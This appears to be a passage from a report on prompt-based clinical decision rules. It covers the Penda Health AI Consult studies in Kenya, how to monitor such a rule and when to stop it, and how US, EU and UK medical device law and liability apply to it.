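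Penda's later tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to review every visit. It runs when a clinician finishes a section of the record, such as the diagnosis, and returns a colour. Green means no concerns, yellow is advice that the clinician can open or ignore, and red is a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that the prompt defines these levels in plain text, with examples and a summary of the relevant guidelines. AI Consult is indirect evidence for plain-text rules because, although its severity levels are written criteria, much of its advice comes from the model's general medical knowledge.

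Penda's staff adjusted the warning levels by editing the prompt. They added examples so that missing vital signs would always produce a red warning. Early versions also gave red warnings for gaps in the patient's history. The gaps were real, but clinicians could not have recorded everything the model flagged as missing, and people who see too many warnings learn to ignore them all. The staff therefore made the threshold for gaps in the history more lenient.

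In the 2025 quality-improvement study, Penda randomly gave half of its clinicians access to AI Consult. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits, and 108 outside doctors rated the records of 5,666 without knowing which group they came from. In the main study period, they found the following reductions in errors:

| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult | Fewer errors per 1,000 visits |
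|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 88 |
| Tests | 10% | 36 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 55 |
| Treatment | 13% | 72 |

The raters often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, with a kappa between 0.22 and 0.29. Random disagreement makes a real difference harder to detect, so it can't easily explain the reductions. The raters also saw only the records, which is a more serious problem because AI Consult encouraged clinicians to write longer notes, and a good decision looks better when the note explains it. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

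The colours corresponded only loosely to the raters' judgments. Treatment errors occurred in 68% of visits where the last treatment warning was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green, so clinicians shouldn't read a green tick as approval. For tests, the error rate was almost the same for each colour.

Patients in the AI group were not clearly more likely to report feeling better. When Penda phoned patients eight days after the visit, 3.8% in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 40% of patients answered.

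Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues soon ran a more rigorous test of outcomes, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). They randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and analysed outcomes for 9,347 patients seen between April and July 2025. Experts judged the main outcome, which was treatment failure within 14 days.

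Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio favoured AI Consult at 0.77, but the reduction was not significant (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). The AI group did worse in the raw results but better in the adjusted ones because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the control group's. If patients at that clinic were sicker than average, the raw figures would make the tool look worse than it was. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

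The tool improved the notes. Reviewers of 2,000 visits were more likely to judge the diagnosis and the treatment plan appropriate in the AI group, with an odds ratio of about 1.7 for each. Agweyu and colleagues found no sign that the tool harmed anyone, though the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

### Why fewer errors may not mean better outcomes

The Kenyan results are more consistent than they look. The 2025 figures imply that, without AI Consult, the raters found a treatment error in about 57% of visits, but fewer than 5% of the patients reached by phone were still unwell after eight days. Most of the errors can't have delayed recovery much. Many primary care patients have infections that clear up whatever the clinician does, and an unnecessary antibiotic is an error even if the patient recovers.

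A small effect on outcomes is also very hard to detect. Suppose that AI Consult prevents 55 diagnostic errors per 1,000 visits, and that one in 50 of those errors would have led to treatment failure within two weeks. The tool then prevents about one failure per 1,000 visits. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20 failures per 1,000 to 19, a trial needs this many patients in each group:

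n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.020 and p₂ = 0.019, n is about 300,000 patients per group, before allowing for patients who share a clinician. The Kenyan trial had fewer than 5,000 per group. Its results make a large benefit unlikely but don't rule out one of this size.

Short follow-up can miss some benefits. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinician thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert about his raised heart rate prompted her to listen to his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital defect. Finding the defect may matter enormously to the boy, but his health two weeks later might have been the same without the discovery.

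Another possibility is that the notes improved more than the care did. The trial found no significant difference in antibiotic use for fever, treatment of high blood pressure or several other practices that don't depend on how well the clinician writes. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, so they are not conclusive, but they give reason to doubt that treatment improved as much as the ratings of the notes did.

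The effect of advice also depends on whether clinicians follow it. Experts reviewed 1,000 visits with red warnings and judged 92% of the warnings mostly or entirely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of the visits, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. In the 2025 study, the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning was about the same in both groups at first. It fell to 20% in the AI group only after Penda improved the software, coached its clinicians and showed them how they compared with colleagues.

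The same losses would affect a diagnostic rule. If Stanford's tool finds 86 of every 100 eligible patients, doctors confirm all 86 and the service sees half of them, only 43 receive the extra care. Better criteria could help the tool find more patients, but the hospital would gain more by finding out why the service doesn't see half of the confirmed patients.

### What to monitor and when to stop

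For each decision, the hospital should log the locked version, the notes the system read, the verdict and quotation for each criterion, and the final result. It should also log whether the result reached a clinician, what the clinician did, and what later happened to the patient. Penda's experience shows why the hospital should log delivery. Early in the 2025 study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after AI Consult had produced several red warnings. Nobody could establish whether the clinician had seen them, because the warnings did not display reliably at the time and Penda was not yet recording whether clinicians acknowledged them.

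Clinicians' voluntary feedback is useful for finding faults but not for measuring accuracy. For that, the hospital needs a clinician to regularly assess a random sample of patients, including unflagged ones, without seeing the output. Penda ran AI Consult silently for clinicians who didn't have access to it, so it could compare how clinicians with and without access behaved when the tool flagged the same problems. A hospital that introduces a rule one department at a time can make the same comparison by running the rule silently in the departments that don't have it yet.

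The team should agree before launch on what will make it stop. Some events justify stopping after a single case:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The output uses another patient's record, or a positive verdict has no evidence | Stop the system and check earlier outputs |
| The model, rules or search window differ from the approved version | Stop until the regression test is complete |
| Results don't reach the clinicians | Return to manual screening until the display works |
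| A patient comes to serious harm and the output may have contributed | Stop that rule while clinicians investigate |

Other problems show up only as a change in how many patients are flagged. Suppose a hospital screens 280 patients a week and normally flags 26% of them, or about 73. The standard deviation is √(280 × 0.26 × 0.74) ≈ 7.3, so chance alone will rarely take the weekly count below 51 or above 95 (three standard deviations either way). A count outside those limits could mean that the rule is wrong or that the hospital admitted sicker patients. Someone should look for the cause that day and stop the rule if they find no harmless explanation.

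The flag rate won't reveal every fault, since a rule can flag the usual number of patients but the wrong ones. Suppose a clinician also checks 50 unflagged patients a week, and about 3% of them normally need the service. Finding six or more in one week would happen by chance about once in five years, so six is a reasonable threshold for stopping. But if the miss rate doubled to 6%, the clinician would find six or more in only about one week in 13. The team should also keep a running total over several months, which will detect a smaller or slower decline.

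Stopping the tool also carries risks, because doctors working without it may miss many patients, as Stanford's doctors did. The hospital can go back to the previous locked version, but it also needs enough staff who can still screen by hand in case that version is affected too.

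## What medical device law asks of prompt-based rules

A hospital also has to find out whether regulators treat its rule as a medical device. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software intended to diagnose or treat disease. In 2016, Congress excluded some decision support software from the definition of a device, on the condition, among others, that a clinician can check the basis of its recommendations. Returning a quotation for every criterion meets only part of the test for this exclusion.

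### The four American criteria

Software has to meet all four criteria to qualify. FDA explains how it interprets them in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it revised on 6 January 2026 and corrected on 29 January. Only the statute is binding. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) recounts complaints that the 2022 version of the guidance added conditions with no basis in the statute.

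The first criterion excludes software that analyses medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns from monitoring equipment. A rule applied to clinic notes normally meets this criterion. It can use a radiologist's report but not the scan, and a laboratory glucose result but not the readings of a continuous glucose monitor. FDA treats hourly heart rates in a patient's record as a pattern, so a clinician who adds a sentence about overnight heart rates to the prompt could make the tool a medical device without changing any code.

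The second requires the software to work with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a practice guideline. FDA expects this information to be based on accepted sources and evidence. A published guideline easily qualifies, but a threshold that a local committee chose for convenience is less likely to.

The third criterion covers software that supports a health professional's judgment without replacing it. Software can meet this criterion by offering a list of options, but not by giving a specific diagnosis or instruction. However, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements. One example is software that sends patients with chronic low back pain either to conservative treatment or to a spine specialist. The same software remains a device if it handles acute back pain after an injury.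 This policy gives less protection than the exclusion because FDA can change it. Software that gives its recommendations to patients does not qualify for either the exclusion or this policy.

The fourth, the independent-review test, requires that the software be intended to let the professional review the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the recommendation. The software has to make this review possible, but the test doesn't depend on whether busy clinicians do it, and experiments give reason to doubt that they do.

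### What the clinician has to see

FDA recommends giving the clinician several kinds of information, in plain language and without overloading them. A plain-text rule supplies some of it:

| FDA's recommendation | Supplied by the rule and its output | Left for the hospital to add |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, intended users and patients | Often the patients | The purpose and the users |
| Inputs, their relevance and their quality | The criteria | Which notes the system reads, and from which dates |
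| The method and its sources | The rule's text and source lines | How the model and any rule executor divide the work |
| The data behind the method, and validation results | Nothing | Test results for the locked version, including its weak spots |
| How this patient matches the criteria, and what is missing | Verdicts, quotations and "not documented" | Evidence against each verdict |

Developers can use other approaches if the clinician can still review the basis for the recommendation. One program that fails this test, in an FDA example, suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Although its developers trained it on 100,000 cases and its users have plenty of time, it is still a device because users cannot see which inputs it used or which variables mattered most. A plain-text rule makes both easier to see.

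The fourth row of the table is harder to satisfy because FDA wants clinicians to be able to judge whether the data behind the software represent their own patients, and a hospital that rents a commercial model doesn't know what is in its training data. The hospital can argue that the recommendation rests on the guideline and the patient's notes, and that the model only matches one to the other. The guidance doesn't discuss language models, so it is unclear whether FDA would accept this argument.

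There is a similar doubt about faithfulness, because a model's stated reasons may not be the real ones. If "the basis" means the guideline and the facts about the patient, the clinician can check both, however the model reached its answer. But FDA also considers it helpful for the clinician to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient, and the stated reasons may not show that. A rule executor strengthens the hospital's position because at least the step from verdicts to decision can be inspected.

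### An unhurried clinic decision and an emergency

Suppose a tool reads a patient's notes before a routine headache appointment. It lists the ID Migraine criteria with a verdict and quotation for each, and suggests that the doctor consider migraine. The tool resembles one of the FDA's examples of software that is not a device, a program that matches patients with end-stage kidney disease to a guideline's treatment options. That program identifies the guideline, shows how the patient meets its criteria and reports missing inputs. The facts that decide whether the headache tool is a device are that it reads only text, advises a professional, shows its sources and leaves time to check them.

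A bare "positive" could still count as a specific diagnostic output, in which case the tool would depend on FDA's enforcement policy. It is also unclear how the test applies to screening a whole archive, because no clinician reviews the basis for leaving a patient unflagged. FDA does accept reminders for preventive care that draw on patients' records, which helps the hospital's case.

A tool that reads emergency department notes and alerts staff to a possible stroke resembles two of FDA's examples of devices. One is software that detects a life-threatening condition, such as stroke or sepsis, and raises an alarm. The other is a program that uses a radiologist's written findings to decide whether to transfer a stroke patient. A tool can therefore be a device even if it reads only text. Adding quotations doesn't change this, because FDA assumes that a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have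 time to review them. The January correction removed a reference to time-critical decisions from the discussion of the third criterion, though the examples still cite "Criterion 3 or 4" for such software. The correction doesn't change the outcome, because failing one criterion is enough to make the software a device.

Most of the repaired migraine rule supports an unhurried decision, but one line returns "urgent review" for a sudden severe headache that might be a bleed. If that line triggers an alert while the patient is in the building, it is probably a device function, even though the rest of the rule may not be. The line about new headaches in patients over 50 is harder to classify, since those patients see a specialist within days. FDA treats a prediction of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours as a device function but gives no general cutoff in hours or days.

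### Edits and new model versions

FDA doesn't review changes to a tool that isn't a device, but the hospital has to check that each edit keeps the tool within the exclusion. The maker of a device needs FDA's authorisation before marketing it, usually through a 510(k), a submission showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no marketed device used generative AI in a regulated way, so the maker of a language model tool may struggle to find a match.

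A device with a 510(k) needs a new one for any major change to its intended use and for any change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, for better or worse. In its guidance on software changes, FDA counts every patch and "tweak" as a design change that the maker must document. Passing the maker's own tests does not remove the need for a submission. Small edits can together require a new 510(k), because the maker has to compare each new version with the one in its last 510(k), not with the previous version.

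For the headache rule, these principles would probably work out as follows:

| Change | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Correcting a spelling mistake that alters no decisions | Document it |
| Fixing executor code that counted the features wrongly | Document it, because the fix restores the authorised design |
| Adding urgent review for new headaches after 50 | New 510(k), because the purpose is to catch a dangerous disease |
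| Clarifying an ambiguous criterion so that some verdicts change | Assess the risk; possibly a new 510(k) |
| Moving to a new model version | Assess the risk; hard to call minor if decisions change |

A *predetermined change control plan* lets the maker agree on changes with the regulator in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), reissued in August 2025, describes three parts: the planned changes, the method for testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the maker can then carry out the listed changes without another submission if it follows the agreed method.

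A plan for the headache rule might allow the maker to move the age limit between 45 and 60 if the guideline changes, or to switch to a later version of the same model. After either change, the new version might have to catch at least 59 of 60 new patients who need urgent review, with a similar limit on false alarms. A plan to "improve the prompt as needed" would not work, because FDA wants a small number of specific changes that the maker can test. Changes must also stay within the device's intended use, so the maker couldn't use the plan to add a screen for another disease. If hospitals can set their own limits, the maker has to explain in the plan which local conditions justify a difference.

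A significant change outside the plan likely needs a new submission, and releasing it without one can make the device illegal to sell. Suppose the provider withdraws the old model and its replacement catches only 57 of the 60 patients. The maker can't use the replacement under the plan, and the old model is no longer available. Even with a plan, the maker therefore needs a contract that gives it enough notice before a model is withdrawn.

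FDA has not settled how device makers should handle updates to a model they don't control. In August 2026, it asked for comments on this and other questions in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which is not guidance and changes no policy. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the possibilities for handling these updates include contracts and technical controls, and formal policy could take months or years.

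### Europe and the United Kingdom

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation has no equivalent of the American independent-review exclusion. Software that a maker intends for diagnosing individual patients is a device, no matter how clearly it displays its reasoning. Under Rule 11 of the 2017 text, software that informs diagnostic or treatment decisions is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration or surgery, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. From class IIa upwards, an independent *notified body* must assess the maker's work. The clinic tool would probably be class IIa and the stroke alert class IIb or III. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed easing some of these rules, so makers should check the current text before planning around a class.

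The AI Act adds a second set of duties, including risk management and human oversight. It treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs assessment by a notified body. The EU postponed these duties in 2026. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The later date applies to the clinic tool, but the maker of the stroke alert should plan for the earlier one because Annex III lists emergency patient triage. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act's demands are excessive and that the amendments mostly delayed them.

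The AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but changes that the maker planned in the original assessment do not count as substantial. This exemption resembles the American change control plan. The device rules may also require a notified body to review significant changes.

Great Britain still uses regulations from 2002, which put much decision support software in the lowest class, where the maker can certify it without outside assessment. In 2022, the government announced that it would move much of this software into higher classes. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules. The British, American and Canadian regulators jointly issued principles for change control plans in August 2025, according to Medmarc's *FDA Guidance on AI Medical Devices*.

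### Software a hospital builds for its own use

Many plain-text rules are never sold, because a hospital writes them and uses them on its own patients. Article 5(5) of the EU Medical Device Regulation exempts such devices from much of the regulation, but the hospital must still meet the basic safety and performance requirements. It must also have a quality management system, publish a declaration, review experience from using the device, and document why no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs. Because no notified body is involved, the tool would probably also fall outside the AI Act's high-risk class, unless it does emergency triage.

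In Great Britain, the 2002 regulations generally don't apply to a device that stays within the organisation that made it, although NHS bodies in England must follow a separate standard for managing the clinical risks of health software. In the United States, licensed practitioners who make devices solely for their own practice don't have to register or submit a 510(k). It is less clear whether a hospital can use this exemption for a rule it runs across all its departments.

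These exemptions become doubtful once the tool leaves the organisation, and a prompt is easy to share. In the EU, a hospital loses the exemption if it gives a working system to another legal entity, such as a neighbouring hospital. If it only publishes the text of its rule, as Stanford did for surgical triage, it has arguably shared medical knowledge rather than a device, but the law wasn't written with prompts in mind.

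### Who answers for an error

Suppose a clinician writes the headache rule, the hospital approves it, a company supplies the model, and a patient with a bleed goes home. Regulators will look first for the maker of the finished product. FDA's discussion paper places the duty to evaluate a device on its manufacturer, even if another company supplies the model. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) adds that a model company could voluntarily file information about its model with FDA, but this would not authorise any medical use. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) points out that, under the Act, a user who repurposes a general system for a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties. A hospital that turns a general model into a diagnostic tool fits this description well.

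Compensation for the patient is a separate question, and the answer depends on what went wrong. The following are estimates from ordinary principles of negligence and contract, not settled law:

| What went wrong | Likely to answer first | What could shift the responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| The author left a danger sign out of the rule | The hospital, which employed the author and approved the rule | The treating doctor knew of the sign and ignored it |
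| The model overlooked a symptom in the notes | The hospital, if it tested the system too little | The doctor had the same notes and didn't read them |
| The company changed the model without notice | The company, if it had promised a fixed version | The hospital had chosen "latest" or skipped its regression test |

The American exclusion may increase the treating doctor's risk of being held liable. A tool is excluded from device regulation because the doctor can review the basis for its recommendations, so after an error the patient's lawyer will ask why the doctor didn't do so. The doctor can reply that the hospital introduced the tool to save reading time. How a court weighs these arguments will depend on state law and on what a reasonable doctor would have done. American courts also disagree about whether software is a "product", which affects whether a patient can sue the model company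 without proving negligence.

European law will soon be clearer on that last point. A new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. The same liability applies to the makers of defective components, which could include a model. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control also becomes liable as a manufacturer.

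A hospital may be liable even if it sells nothing. In *Veedfald*, a 2001 case under the previous directive, a Danish public hospital had prepared a defective fluid for flushing a donor kidney, and the fluid ruined the kidney. The EU's Court of Justice held that the hospital could not avoid liability on the ground that its care was publicly funded. The case concerned a fluid rather than a diagnostic rule, and courts still have to decide whether editing a prompt is a substantial modification. But a hospital that writes, approves and runs its own rule should expect patients to treat it as the manufacturer.
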